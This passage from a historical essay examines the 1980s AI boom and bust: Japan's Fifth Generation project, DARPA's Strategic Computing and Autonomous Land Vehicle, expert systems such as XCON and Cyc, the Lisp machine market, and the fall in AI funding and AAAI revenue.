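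In the same paper, ICOT's researchers timed two programs that work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. The older program took 112.5 seconds to analyse one sentence, and the newer one took 1.75 seconds, about 64 times less. Both ran on a VAX, an ordinary commercial computer, so the gain came from better software rather than special hardware. But the sentence had five possible grammatical structures. A program needs to know something about what the sentence means to choose between them, and ICOT could not speed up that part.

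ICOT had also tied its software to its own hardware. Kahaner reported that in 1993 anyone who wanted to run the large programs needed one of ICOT's inference machines. A version for Unix, the standard operating system in research laboratories, was good only for learning the language. MITI paid for two more years of work to move the software to Unix. If the Unix software had been available in 1988, other laboratories might have built applications that ICOT did not, although they would have faced the same shortage of written knowledge.

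### Was it basic research?

Some good evidence supports Garvey's defence of the project as basic research that Feigenbaum misrepresented as a threat. Furukawa recalled that the planners wanted to stop catching up with foreign technology and instead contribute to world science, "with all its inherent risks". MITI invited foreign institutes to take part and published interim results. Fuchi wrote in 1987, halfway through the project, that it "does not directly include machine translation" and would only supply some of the technology for it. By then, work on electronic dictionaries had moved to a separate institute.

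Gaines pointed out that many foreign reporters had also confused ICOT's project with another that MITI was funding at the same time, to build supercomputers for scientific arithmetic. The supercomputer project threatened American companies in an established market, while the nearest rivals to ICOT's machines were Lisp machines, which had a small, specialised market.

The list of applications came from Japan. JIPDEC had included machine translation in 1981 and 1982, and had told the Japanese public that the project would meet international competition and give the country "bargaining power". Gaines thought the project's underlying purpose was consumer products. The semiconductor industry was already making about 25 chips a year for every person on Earth, and Gaines argued that only the consumer market could absorb future production, and that consumers would buy enough computers only if they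 could talk to them. Gaines inferred this purpose from the economics, and MITI had not announced it, but it fits JIPDEC's emphasis on untrained users.

The defence is therefore fair to ICOT's researchers, who did roughly what Fuchi said they were doing. Ross Overbeek of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States told the Los Angeles Times that the Japanese had pioneered some aspects of parallel logic programming. The defence is less fair as applied to the planners, who obtained the money by describing life in the 1990s in terms that ICOT's research could not fulfil within ten years. ICOT later reduced the project's scope.

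### DARPA's plan

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983) based its case on the inflexibility of military computers. In a recent conflict, one side used a radar that tracked aircraft automatically, and the other side, which owned the same radar, found a way to defeat it. Four aircraft approached together and then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at their average position until it lost them all. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could change the program, so engineers at home had to rewrite it and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA wanted computers that could cope with such surprises.

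DARPA proposed three applications. One was an autonomous land vehicle for missions such as reconnaissance. Another, the Pilot's Associate, would take over routine work in a fighter cockpit and understand spoken commands. The third was a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group judge what the enemy intended and choose a response. DARPA called its method "pull" because the applications would create demand for better vision, speech and expert systems, which would in turn create demand for faster computers.

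The vehicle had the most detailed specification. It was to travel up to 50 km across country, plan its own route from a digital map, and move at up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated that navigation would require an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules per second. Existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 rules per second, so DARPA needed about three times as many rules and 70 to 140 times the speed.

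Vision required a bigger jump in computing power. An experimental robot in a university corridor needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. To move at walking pace, it would have needed about a thousand times as much computing power. An outdoor vehicle would need still more, because it would move faster and have to process far more complicated scenes. DARPA's plan estimated in one passage that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, and in a later passage that it would need a trillion operations. The most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions per second. The vehicle's computers also had to weigh less than 500 pounds and use less power than an electric heater.

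All these figures came from scaling up laboratory experiments. DARPA assumed that existing kinds of programs would work outdoors with more rules and faster machines. It planned on 30,000 rules for expert systems in general. The following year, Chandrasekaran used the same number as his example of misplaced faith in size.

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the programme in its first five years. By its own later count, it spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. In their book on the programme, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman found that its two founders had disagreed about it from the start. Robert Kahn, a computer scientist who had helped to create the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, wanted to fund research across many areas and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on applications because Congress and the armed services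 would not pay for anything less definite. The plan included both approaches but no method for combining them.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clint Kelly, who organised the vehicle project for DARPA, asked experienced computer vision researchers what schedule was reasonable. He thought their answers were far too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he found too easy and they found too hard.

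In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million over three and a half years, to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver. The University of Maryland provided the first vision software. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) listed a demonstration for every year up to 1990. DARPA had already eased its goals by moving the 50 km journey from open country to roads and lowering the top speed from 60 to 50 km/h.

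| Year | Target, from Leighty and Lane | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | Met by the end of the year |
| 1986 | 5 km of road with obstacles, at up to 20 km/h | Road-following went well in June; obstacles had to wait until November 1987, when the vehicle passed them at up to 8 km/h |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route the software planned | A team from Hughes, another contractor, achieved a self-planned cross-country drive that summer |
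| 1988 | 20 km through a road network, using landmarks | None: DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles, at up to 10 km/h | None |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h | None |

The vehicle was an eight-ton fibreglass box on eight wheels, about three metres high, with room inside for racks of computers and a colour video camera at the front. For the early runs, one program found the edges of the road in each image and calculated a series of points along its centre. A second program compared these points with earlier ones to check that they were plausible, then worked out a path, and a third steered. The path was partly a guess because the vehicle moved faster than the computers could process the view ahead.

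In May 1985 DARPA's autonomous vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, which is slower than most people walk. (Leighty and Lane gave 5 km/h, perhaps the speed on the better stretches.) The rules allowed it to drive without vision for a quarter of the distance, but it used its vision for 870 metres. DARPA said that this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. Later that year it reached 10 km/h, but the computer took 1.75 seconds to find the road in each image, so the vehicle travelled almost five metres between one analysed image and the next.

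The engineers then found that outdoor conditions varied so much that the same program could succeed in one test and fail in the next. The software could distinguish the road from the dirt beside it, but not when heavy vehicles had tracked dirt onto the tarmac. Tree shadows and repaired patches of road also caused errors, as did glare from polished pebbles in autumn, when the sun was lower.

No single method of finding the road worked everywhere. Maryland's first program had worked in the laboratory, but on the track it sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. The engineers replaced it with a program that assumed the ground was perfectly flat, which was quick but worked only on flat ground. A third program could handle hills but not curves. A fourth could handle both, but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Faster hardware would have fixed the fourth program's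 speed, but it would not have helped the engineers choose a method for a road they had never seen. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who had their own vehicle, concluded as late as 1991 that no one vision system could handle every kind of road.

This is an example of brittleness, in which a system fails abruptly on cases just outside those its builders foresaw. Here it appeared in a field that had little to do with rules taken from specialists. It also fits what Dreyfus wrote in 1965 about the human sense of what deserves attention, which nobody knew how to program.

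The demonstrations made matters worse. DARPA had added the May 1985 run at short notice, perhaps to impress Congress during the budget hearings. Kelly issued press releases and invited reporters to watch, so the company had to avoid a public failure. Its engineers bought standard components and wrote software for the exact conditions of the next test. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not try it in a car park. The team ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

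All this left little time for research. DARPA had wanted university groups to try out experimental software on the vehicle, but it was usually busy. It was also in Denver, far from most of the groups, and its computers did not run Unix or connect to the ARPANET. Martin Marietta started work in 1984, but some of the research groups whose results it needed did not have contracts until August 1985 or later.

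By 1987 the company had rebuilt the vehicle, its software was easier to change, and Carnegie Mellon was supplying programs and advice. During the Hughes test that summer, the vehicle drove around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops on a route that software had selected from map data, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. On 5 November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h above the target, and steered around plastic dustbins.

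A panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the yearly targets and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared laboratory. Few used it, and those who did mostly wanted to collect images to take home. Keeping it running would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army had no plans for robot combat vehicles, and one officer complained that DARPA's vehicle was huge, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

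The vehicle met its obstacle target about a year late and its cross-country target on time. Its sponsor then ended the tests before trying it against the much harder targets for 1988 to 1990. Its trouble with shadows and dirt suggests it would have missed them.

### What Strategic Computing achieved

Carnegie Mellon's vehicle outlasted it. Ron Ohlander, the DARPA official who spoke on the 1984 panel, had worried from the beginning that demonstrations would displace research, and had paid the university to work separately. In 1986 it began testing Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van, at ten centimetres per second. The researchers could go slowly because no reporters were watching. In the early 1990s a successor, built on an Army truck, reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on a motorway, well above the speed in the 1983 plan, although on a much easier surface. It used neural networks, which Strategic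 Computing had largely dismissed. These programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

Speech recognition did best against its written targets, and the planners' assumption about scale was roughly right in this area. DARPA wanted a system by 1986 that could recognise 100 words from a known speaker in a noisy cockpit, and one by 1992 that could recognise sentences from any speaker, with a 10,000-word vocabulary. According to Roland and Shiman, the speech and language projects met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan, partly because much faster computers became available.

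Parallel computing was also a qualified success. DARPA supported several machines with many processors, including the Connection Machine, and showed that they could do useful work. But they were very hard to program, and the Connection Machine's maker later stopped making hardware. Two expert systems went into service with the Navy. A logistics program, which DARPA added later, helped to plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and some people said that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme. Roland and Shiman repeated this claim without endorsing it, and its supporters had an obvious interest in making it.

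The failures were in the areas DARPA had considered strongest. The plan had called progress in expert systems "perhaps the most stunning" of recent advances. DARPA paid for a general-purpose expert system that would combine all the best reasoning techniques and serve every application, but its contractors could not get the techniques to work together. DARPA also cancelled the Pilot's Associate after it had produced some useful parts.

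Roland and Shiman concluded that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Researchers produced good components, but nobody joined them into the intelligent machines that DARPA had described to Congress. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and the programme went through at least eight management schemes. Ohlander's scheme was the most direct attempt to connect the components. One contractor in each field would collect everyone else's software, make it work together, and pass it on to the applications. Carnegie Mellon took this job for computer vision, and soon found it easier to write its own software than to adapt programs other groups had written for laboratory conditions.

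Roland and Shiman compared Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft. Apollo's managers could draw up a schedule because they had nearly all the components or could see how to make them. Strategic Computing depended on components that people had yet to invent and might never invent, so no one could schedule their assembly.

The comparison with Apollo is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the verdict about connection. For the land vehicle at least, missing connections mattered less than the lack of a vision program that could cope with ordinary roads. Better management might have brought Carnegie Mellon's work to Denver sooner, but that work had the same weakness.

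Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT provide less evidence about AI. They were part of a wider Western response to Japan, in which, as Gaines put it, research "quickly reoriented to match the Japanese program". But both also funded work on microchips, software engineering and computer interfaces, and aimed more broadly to get companies and universities to work together. Their success or failure therefore depended mostly on how well that industrial policy worked rather than on whether machines could reason.

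### Official targets as forecasts

The Japanese and American plans are unusually useful for checking old claims about AI because they contain numbers and dates. It is less clear whose beliefs the numbers represented. The vision researchers thought Kelly's schedule was too ambitious before the project began, and Cooper wanted specific military products partly because they would help him win support in Congress. DARPA's failure to meet such targets showed that the officials had promised too much, but the scientists' own forecasts had been more cautious and were never published as targets.

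Sponsors also control what the public learns afterwards. DARPA never issued a final assessment of Strategic Computing. It let the programme fade from view and moved its computing money towards high-performance machines for numerical work. Congress's auditors noticed this in 1993, but Congress did not ask for an explanation. Roland and Shiman could not find a total for the programme's spending, and Roland obtained the billion-dollar figure only through a freedom of information request. They also suggested that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail, because the agency deliberately takes risks. If so, the failure of one DARPA project is weak evidence about its field.

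The failure of a method also does not rule out the goal. The engineers in Denver showed that 1987 vision software, running on 1987 computers, could not reliably find a road. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and computers translate between Japanese and English for anyone with a phone. Both rely on neural networks trained on very large numbers of examples, an approach that neither programme had made central to its plans. A forecaster in 1993 would have been wrong to call these goals unreachable, but right to say they were more than ten years away.

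The records are better evidence of how well insiders could judge their own field. In 1983 DARPA had access to most of the leading AI researchers in the United States. It expected a great deal from expert systems and vision, but these were the programme's biggest disappointments, while speech recognition met its ten-year targets.

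## Expert systems in company use: what lasted and what failed

DARPA's contractors could not build a general-purpose expert system, but many companies were already using expert systems that each did a single job. Some saved a great deal of money, but most of the early ones went out of use within about ten years, often because companies could not keep maintaining them.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

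The best-known system was XCON, which configured DEC's computers. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so almost every machine was different. A typical one had about 90 parts. Someone had to check each order for missing parts, add them, and work out where each part went. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with conventional programs.

John McDermott started work on XCON in December 1978, with a few days of tuition and two manuals. According to *The Formative Years*, his history of the project, the prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. DEC's specialists then pointed out mistakes in its output, and McDermott corrected or added rules. By September the program had about 750. The often-quoted figure of 480 counts only the rules about configuration. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), whose title is an earlier name for XCON, gives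 a total of 772, which includes the rules that did more general work.

DEC tested XCON in late 1979 on 50 real orders. Six specialists checked the results and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. Regular use began in January 1980, and people at DEC expected XCON to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups. Two of these, data-entry errors and complaints about configurations that were actually correct, were not XCON's fault. The other three were faults in its rules or component descriptions, which implies that XCON itself caused problems in roughly a quarter of orders, close to the test's rate of 12 mistakes in 50 orders. DEC had fixed those 12 mistakes, but new orders exposed other faults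 about as often.

DEC persisted and set up a group of 12 people to run and extend the program. The rule count shows how the work grew. The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's, and the last is from *A Knowledge-Based Configurator* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for testing |
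| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten version with fewer redundant rules |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants |
| Later in the 1980s | As many as 6,000 | Covers many more products |

DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, put the savings from XCON alone at $25 million. The two figures are compatible, but DEC also sold computers to companies that wanted expert systems, so it had a reason to make its own look good. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each cost $200,000 a year, a generous guess for the time, the total would be about $12 million. XCON was therefore probably worth having even if the savings were only half what DEC claimed. Few other companies could spread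 the cost of such a team over so many complicated orders.

### DuPont's small systems

The chemical company DuPont kept its costs down by having ordinary employees write their own expert systems. Ed Mahler, who ran its AI programme, offered two-day courses in a few cheap expert system shells. Staff who already used personal computers then wrote small programs for problems they knew well. According to Rounds's *Small Tailored Expert Systems for Private Companies*, which cites a 1987 telephone interview with Mahler, the programme had trained about 800 people since October 1985, and they had written hundreds of simple applications. Mahler put the annual return at around 700 percent.

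That return looks inflated, because the investment included only the cost of training and left out the hours employees spent writing and updating rules. Mahler was also describing his own programme. Time reported that DuPont had 200 systems in use and that Mahler expected 2,000 by 1990.

Even so, DuPont avoided some of DEC's difficulties. Its specialists wrote the rules themselves, so no knowledge engineer had to interview them. They also used the programs and would notice when something went wrong. But these programs were small aids for people who already understood the problem. They did not replace scarce experts, which was the prospect that had made expert systems so attractive to investors.

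Ingersoll Rand, a machinery manufacturer, tried something similar with fewer visible results. Rounds reported that the company had briefed about 450 managers and trained 65 employees, who had completed two systems and were working on about a dozen more.

### How many systems survived

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the most useful evidence on what later happened to commercial expert systems. Gill took a 1987 catalogue of these systems and traced the histories of an important subset through a telephone survey. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, but about a third were still thriving.

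Gill concluded that many systems had short lives because users did not accept them, the developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from building the system to maintaining it. Gill did not attribute these short lives to poor technical performance or disappointing savings.

Of all the expert systems that companies started, probably less than a third lasted, because a catalogue of applications was unlikely to include projects that never got beyond a trial. The figure is also hard to interpret without a similar one for ordinary software, which companies abandon too.

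The managerial and technical causes of failure overlap. When a developer leaves, a program can stay in use if someone else can understand and change it. At DEC, new staff needed about three months to become proficient in XCON's programming language, and Wright and colleagues wrote that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. A company with a single trained developer could easily lose the system when that person took another job. Gill would count this as a failure to retain staff, but the difficulty of reading and changing the rules also contributed to the loss of the system.

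Counts of systems in use vary widely because people counted different things. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, a trade newsletter from Cutter Information Corp. dated January 1990, estimated that there were several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that expert systems were used very little, and often in routine roles. Large systems that did important work every day seem to have been rare. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a system that turned astronomers' requests into detailed instructions for planning observations, and calls it one of "a very few"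 rule-based systems ever to become operational.

### Why the systems were hard to build and keep

Brittleness was the most obvious weakness of expert systems. Rules about blood infections don't specify when they stop applying. Given a patient with another illness, a program using those rules could keep looking for a bacterium, whereas a doctor would probably realise that the case belonged to another specialist. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert system boom with the current one, describes results at or beyond the edge of a system's knowledge as "unreliable at best". Adding rules extends that knowledge but does not enable the program to detect cases that fall outside it.

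Extracting the specialists' knowledge was slow because they could not simply list it. McDermott found that they supplied much of it only when they saw the program make a mistake. DEC's experts wrongly swore that they had told him everything relevant about two parts of the job. He was also surprised that special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. A prototype that handled ordinary orders therefore looked much closer to finished than it was.

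XCON was also a favourable case. Engineers had designed the machines and written down many of the constraints on how the parts fitted together, whereas medicine has no designer to supply such documentation. McDermott thought he had been lucky to start with DEC's VAX computers. The older PDP-11 range had more than ten times as many components and more ambiguous constraints, and he doubted that DEC would have adopted the program if he had started with that range. The Dreyfus brothers had argued that rules would miss most of what experts know, but XCON is a poor test of this claim because so much of its subject already consisted of rules.

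As systems grew, rules also began to interfere with each other. XCON's programming language had a way of choosing when several rules applied at once: if one rule used all the facts that another did and more besides, the more specific rule went first. This is usually sensible, since a specific rule is often an exception to a general one. But it can cause trouble, as in this invented example of a system that configures computers:

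- Rule 1: If a disk drive has no place yet, put it in the main cabinet.
- Rule 2: If a disk drive is in the main cabinet, add a short cable to connect it.

Suppose that a customer orders a large drive. Rule 1 puts it in the main cabinet, Rule 2 adds the cable, and the computer works. The engineers then learn that large drives overheat in the main cabinet, so they add another rule:

- Rule 3: If a disk drive has no place yet and it is a large model, put it in the side cabinet.

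When the same order arrives again, Rules 1 and 3 both apply, and the program chooses Rule 3 because it is more specific. The drive goes in the side cabinet. Rule 1 no longer applies, because the drive now has a place, and Rule 2 doesn't apply, because the drive isn't in the main cabinet. The program no longer concludes that the order needs a cable, so the customer receives a drive that isn't connected to anything.

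Rule 3 is correct, and nobody changed Rule 2. The error comes from an unwritten assumption that every drive would be in the main cabinet. The engineers can add a fourth rule for long cables, but only after they discover the problem, and another rule may depend on the number of cables.

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. There are 297,606 pairs among 772 rules and almost 18 million among 6,000. Most pairs never affect each other. McDermott had divided configuration into stages, and on average only three different rules could directly follow any given one. He reported in 1981 that his team had added major new abilities with almost no change to existing rules. But he had found that adding knowledge bit by bit made the program convoluted, and he expected to rewrite it more than once. According to Wright and colleagues, DEC later had to divide the rules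 into modules and develop special techniques to keep maintenance manageable.

Expert systems also did not learn. A human configurer who forgets a cable will probably remember it next time, but XCON would repeat the error until someone changed a rule. This mattered a great deal at DEC, which estimated that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. If that rate applied to all 6,000 rules, the staff had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, or 10 to 12 every working day, just to keep the program from getting worse. Datamation's *Years After Hype, Expert Systems Paying Off for Some* quoted a practitioner who said the systems needed far more "care and feeding" than people had expected.

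Finally, many systems fitted badly with companies' databases. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation, which several people may handle over several days. Each needs the current record, so an expert system advising them has to read and update the same database. Many early products ran on separate workstations and could not do this easily. Phillips (1999) listed incompatibility with clients' internal systems among the reasons AI firms struggled, in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis that drew on more than twenty interviews with people from the industry. Cutter reported that the first large expert system that many people could use at once appeared in 1989.

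Even a system that avoided all these problems could save little if the task it automated was a small part of someone's job. Senator points out that doctors spend relatively little of their time on diagnosis, so a perfect diagnostic program would have saved them less time than its builders might have hoped.

### The companies that sold the tools

Firms that sold shells hoped to sell the same product to thousands of customers, as database companies did. But customers still had to write and maintain the rules, which cost more than the shell itself. Although the technology was meant to reduce the need for experts, this work required a new kind of expert. Haigh argues that most companies never developed the necessary skills, and that AI specialists were expensive to hire because they were scarce.

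Senator similarly says that customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their industry. Vendors found this hard to supply, because collecting the knowledge was most of the work and much of it applied to only one customer. Cutter notes that early attempts to sell ready-made expert systems had failed. Many tool vendors ended up earning much of their money from consulting. Consulting could be a decent business, but each new customer required more staff, so it could not grow as cheaply as software sales. Phillips blames the firms' confusion about whether they sold products or consulting, as well as founders who came from universities and had little management experience.

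Cutter estimated that American tool vendors took in about $105 million in 1989, including their consulting, up from $88 million the year before, though its figures were rough and came partly from the vendors. The growth came mainly from tools for mainframes, the large central computers on which companies kept their records. In the same issue, Cutter declared that "the AI winter is over" and predicted several prosperous years for the surviving firms. But investors had expected far more. Gill wrote that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

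The four leading American tool companies lasted well beyond the boom without becoming important. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

### Why Lisp machines failed

The makers of Lisp machines had a different problem, which was that their customers could keep using the same software on a cheaper computer.

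The machines' advantages in the early 1980s included speed, good programming tools and large displays. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, recommended such machines for "exploratory programming", in which programmers work out what a program should do while writing it. This suited AI research, where nobody could specify the finished program in advance.

But Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, including many customers with no interest in AI. Designing a processor costs about the same however many machines the company sells. A hypothetical $50 million design would add $10,000 to the price of each machine if the company sold 5,000, but only $100 if it sold 500,000. The larger company can also afford to design a faster processor sooner. A specialized processor therefore has to start out much better and stay better to justify its price.

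Lisp machines lost that lead. By 1989 Lucid, a software company, sold a version of Lisp that ran on computers from IBM, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and others. Cutter reported that Lisp had become much faster over the previous few years. It estimated that Lisp machines still made up about a fifth of the hardware used for expert systems, but that customers had bought most of them before 1989. Symbolics, the best-known maker, was turning to software.

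The makers of specialised AI hardware would have sold more machines if expert systems had met the forecasts, so their failure was partly tied to the wider disappointment. But a larger AI market would also have attracted Sun and IBM, which could sell machines at lower prices. The collapse showed that specialised hardware had lost its advantage, but it provides very little evidence about AI itself.

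### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

One response to brittleness was to give computers the everyday knowledge that people fall back on when their specialised knowledge runs out. A medical program with this knowledge could, for example, reject a record that listed a patient as older than their mother. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researcher, set out to supply such knowledge with Cyc, a project at the American research consortium MCC.

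Lenat thought Cyc would need hand-coding only at the beginning. According to Haigh, Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc would then know enough to understand books and newspapers, and could learn the rest by reading. It might even invent new rules of thumb. This plan would address the expense of extracting knowledge and expert systems' inability to learn, but only if Cyc got far enough to learn by reading.

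Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those figures seem too high for Cyc alone, since 400 people would have used up Lenat's 2,000 person-years in five years. They may describe the whole consortium, which also worked on other technologies. In 1994 the project moved to a private company, which has continued to develop and license it. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, about 5,000 times as many as XCON had at its largest.

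Cyc never reached the stage at which it could learn everything else by reading. Haigh suggests that this was partly because it is impossible to build a single consistent body of knowledge. Even simple facts depend on context. A tomato, for example, is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. A person moves between these meanings without noticing, but someone has to tell a rule-based system which one applies. This resembles the problem of the missing cable in the example above, except that the rules now cover all of everyday life.

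Cyc is the strongest evidence against the idea that rule-based systems failed only because companies gave up too early. Its developers worked on it for decades, and it still did not produce the general understanding Lenat expected. Written knowledge still has some use, since the company has found customers for Cyc. Machines can also learn from reading, as language models later did without a hand-built foundation.

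### Did ordinary software absorb the technology?

Many people from the field say that expert systems disappeared because they succeeded. Phillips took the title of her thesis from a related complaint that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked. Senator writes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, and that work on expert systems influenced programming languages.

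If-then instructions in modern software are not evidence that expert systems lasted, because ordinary programs contained them long before MYCIN. Some similar ideas also arose outside AI. Haigh notes that "frames", a method AI researchers used to organise knowledge about types of objects, closely resembled object-oriented programming, which other computer scientists were developing at about the same time. A better test is whether companies continued to keep specialist knowledge separate from the program that applies it, since this was the distinctive feature of an expert system.

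AT&T's PROSE, which Wright and colleagues described in 1993, passes that test. It configured telephone equipment, much as XCON configured computers, and its developers had learned from XCON's difficulties. PROSE held descriptions of each product and the limits on its parts, instead of thousands of rules about what to do next. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so the two kinds together could total no more than seven. The software could detect many contradictions between descriptions automatically, before a customer's order exposed them.

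PROSE also shared data with the company's ordering, billing and manufacturing systems. Specifications for one product had usually taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, but PROSE could send a valid order at once. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as quickly as DEC's, so people still had to update the knowledge by hand, but its new form made this easier. This account comes from PROSE's developers, though staff were already using PROSE for real orders.

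Cutter predicted the same shift in 1990. It expected the term "knowledge-based systems" to soon replace "expert systems", and companies to build the technology into their main computers. It thought this would make expert systems an important part of business success throughout the 1990s. The technique did survive, but mostly as one component among many, in jobs such as configuration where the rules were explicit and the savings justified the upkeep.

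Absorption therefore explains what happened to the software better than it supports the forecasts. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted that machines holding the knowledge of whole professions would become the main source of national wealth. A program that checks whether a telephone shelf has enough slots is valuable to the company that sells the shelf, but it is a very small part of what they predicted.

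## How deep the downturn was: budgets, meetings and publications

Most commercial expert systems had gone out of use by the early 1990s, but that alone doesn't show how badly AI as a whole suffered. In the United States, funding for AI, interest in it and trust in its promises all fell. However, companies selling AI fared much worse than AI researchers, and some governments abroad maintained or increased their spending on AI.

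### Research budgets

DARPA's computing office had $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million by 1989, a fall of about a third, or roughly 40 percent after inflation. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990.

These cuts were deep, but DARPA kept funding AI. In 1989 the office still had about two thirds of its earlier budget, so the usual statement that Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988 wrongly suggests that the money ran out.

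Some of the budget pressure was unrelated to AI. In December 1985, Congress passed a law setting lower and lower limits on the federal deficit. In his Communications of the ACM column on the end of the boom, Haigh lists Reagan-era budget cuts among the causes of DARPA's retreat.

However, DARPA was still spending heavily on other computing research. By September 1988 it had awarded $55.7 million in contracts for a new generation of parallel computers. That was more than its annual budget for AI and robotics, although the contracts probably ran for several years. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, thought AI was short of new ideas. He also moved money within AI, cutting expert systems by over 40 percent while giving more to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's Navlab.

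DARPA had planned to reduce its budget for basic AI research from about $35 million to $30.6 million, but cut it to $21.8 million. If the planned reduction reflected general austerity and the rest reflected doubts about AI, then doubts accounted for about two thirds of the cut. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the fact that DARPA restored much of the money for 1991 after its AI managers argued for the field inside the agency.

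DARPA's figures leave out other American sponsors, such as the National Science Foundation, and companies' own laboratories. Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, *Between the Booms*, is useful on funding more broadly but gives no totals. Haigh writes that AI grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers.

Several governments abroad did not cut AI funding when DARPA did. Spending on Japan's Fifth Generation project averaged about 5.5 billion yen a year from 1985 to 1988 and 7 billion a year from 1989 to 1991, based on totals that Kahaner relayed. The increase is weak evidence of continuing faith in AI, because Japan had committed itself to a ten-year project. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to a history that Haigh cites.

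In 1994, six of the European Commission's 30 Networks of Excellence, which linked research groups in different countries, were devoted to AI. This figure comes from the minutes of that year's assembly of ECCAI, the umbrella body for European AI societies (ECCAI, 1994), where delegates also heard that the Commission barely knew ECCAI existed. The figure doesn't show how much money AI received, but officials would hardly have devoted a fifth of the networks to a field they had given up on.

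### The trade show empties

The accounts of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which hosted the 1984 panel on the "AI winter", provide some of the clearest figures on the commercial slump. Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's developers and AAAI's treasurer from 1986 to 1992, recalled in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the expert system boom had brought the society substantial income from conferences, trade shows and magazine advertising. The table compares three years, in thousands of dollars, using accounts that AAAI published in 1988, 1990 and 1993.

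| Profit or loss from | 1987 | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade exhibits | 380 | 386 | 11 |
| Tutorials | 594 | 326 | 87 |
| Memberships | 319 | 324 | 306 |
| *AI Magazine* | 102 | −47 | −139 |
| All activities and investments, after expenses and grants | 1,164 | 449 | 175 |

Revenue from exhibits roughly halved between 1989 and 1992, from $516,000 to $273,000. Profit on exhibits fell by 97 percent, which overstates how many exhibitors left, because the cost of putting the exhibits on doubled. Tutorials are a better guide to newcomers' interest, because people took them to learn the subject, and tutorial revenue fell by 63 percent over the same three years.

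The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, yet AAAI's exhibits were as profitable in 1989 as they had been two years earlier. Most of the damage came after January 1990, when Cutter's newsletter announced that the AI winter was over. The American recession of 1990 and 1991 may have contributed, but AAAI's new treasurer told its council in March 1993 that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because industry had turned to other areas. The organisers of AAAI's conference on practical applications also reported a significant drop in submitted papers.

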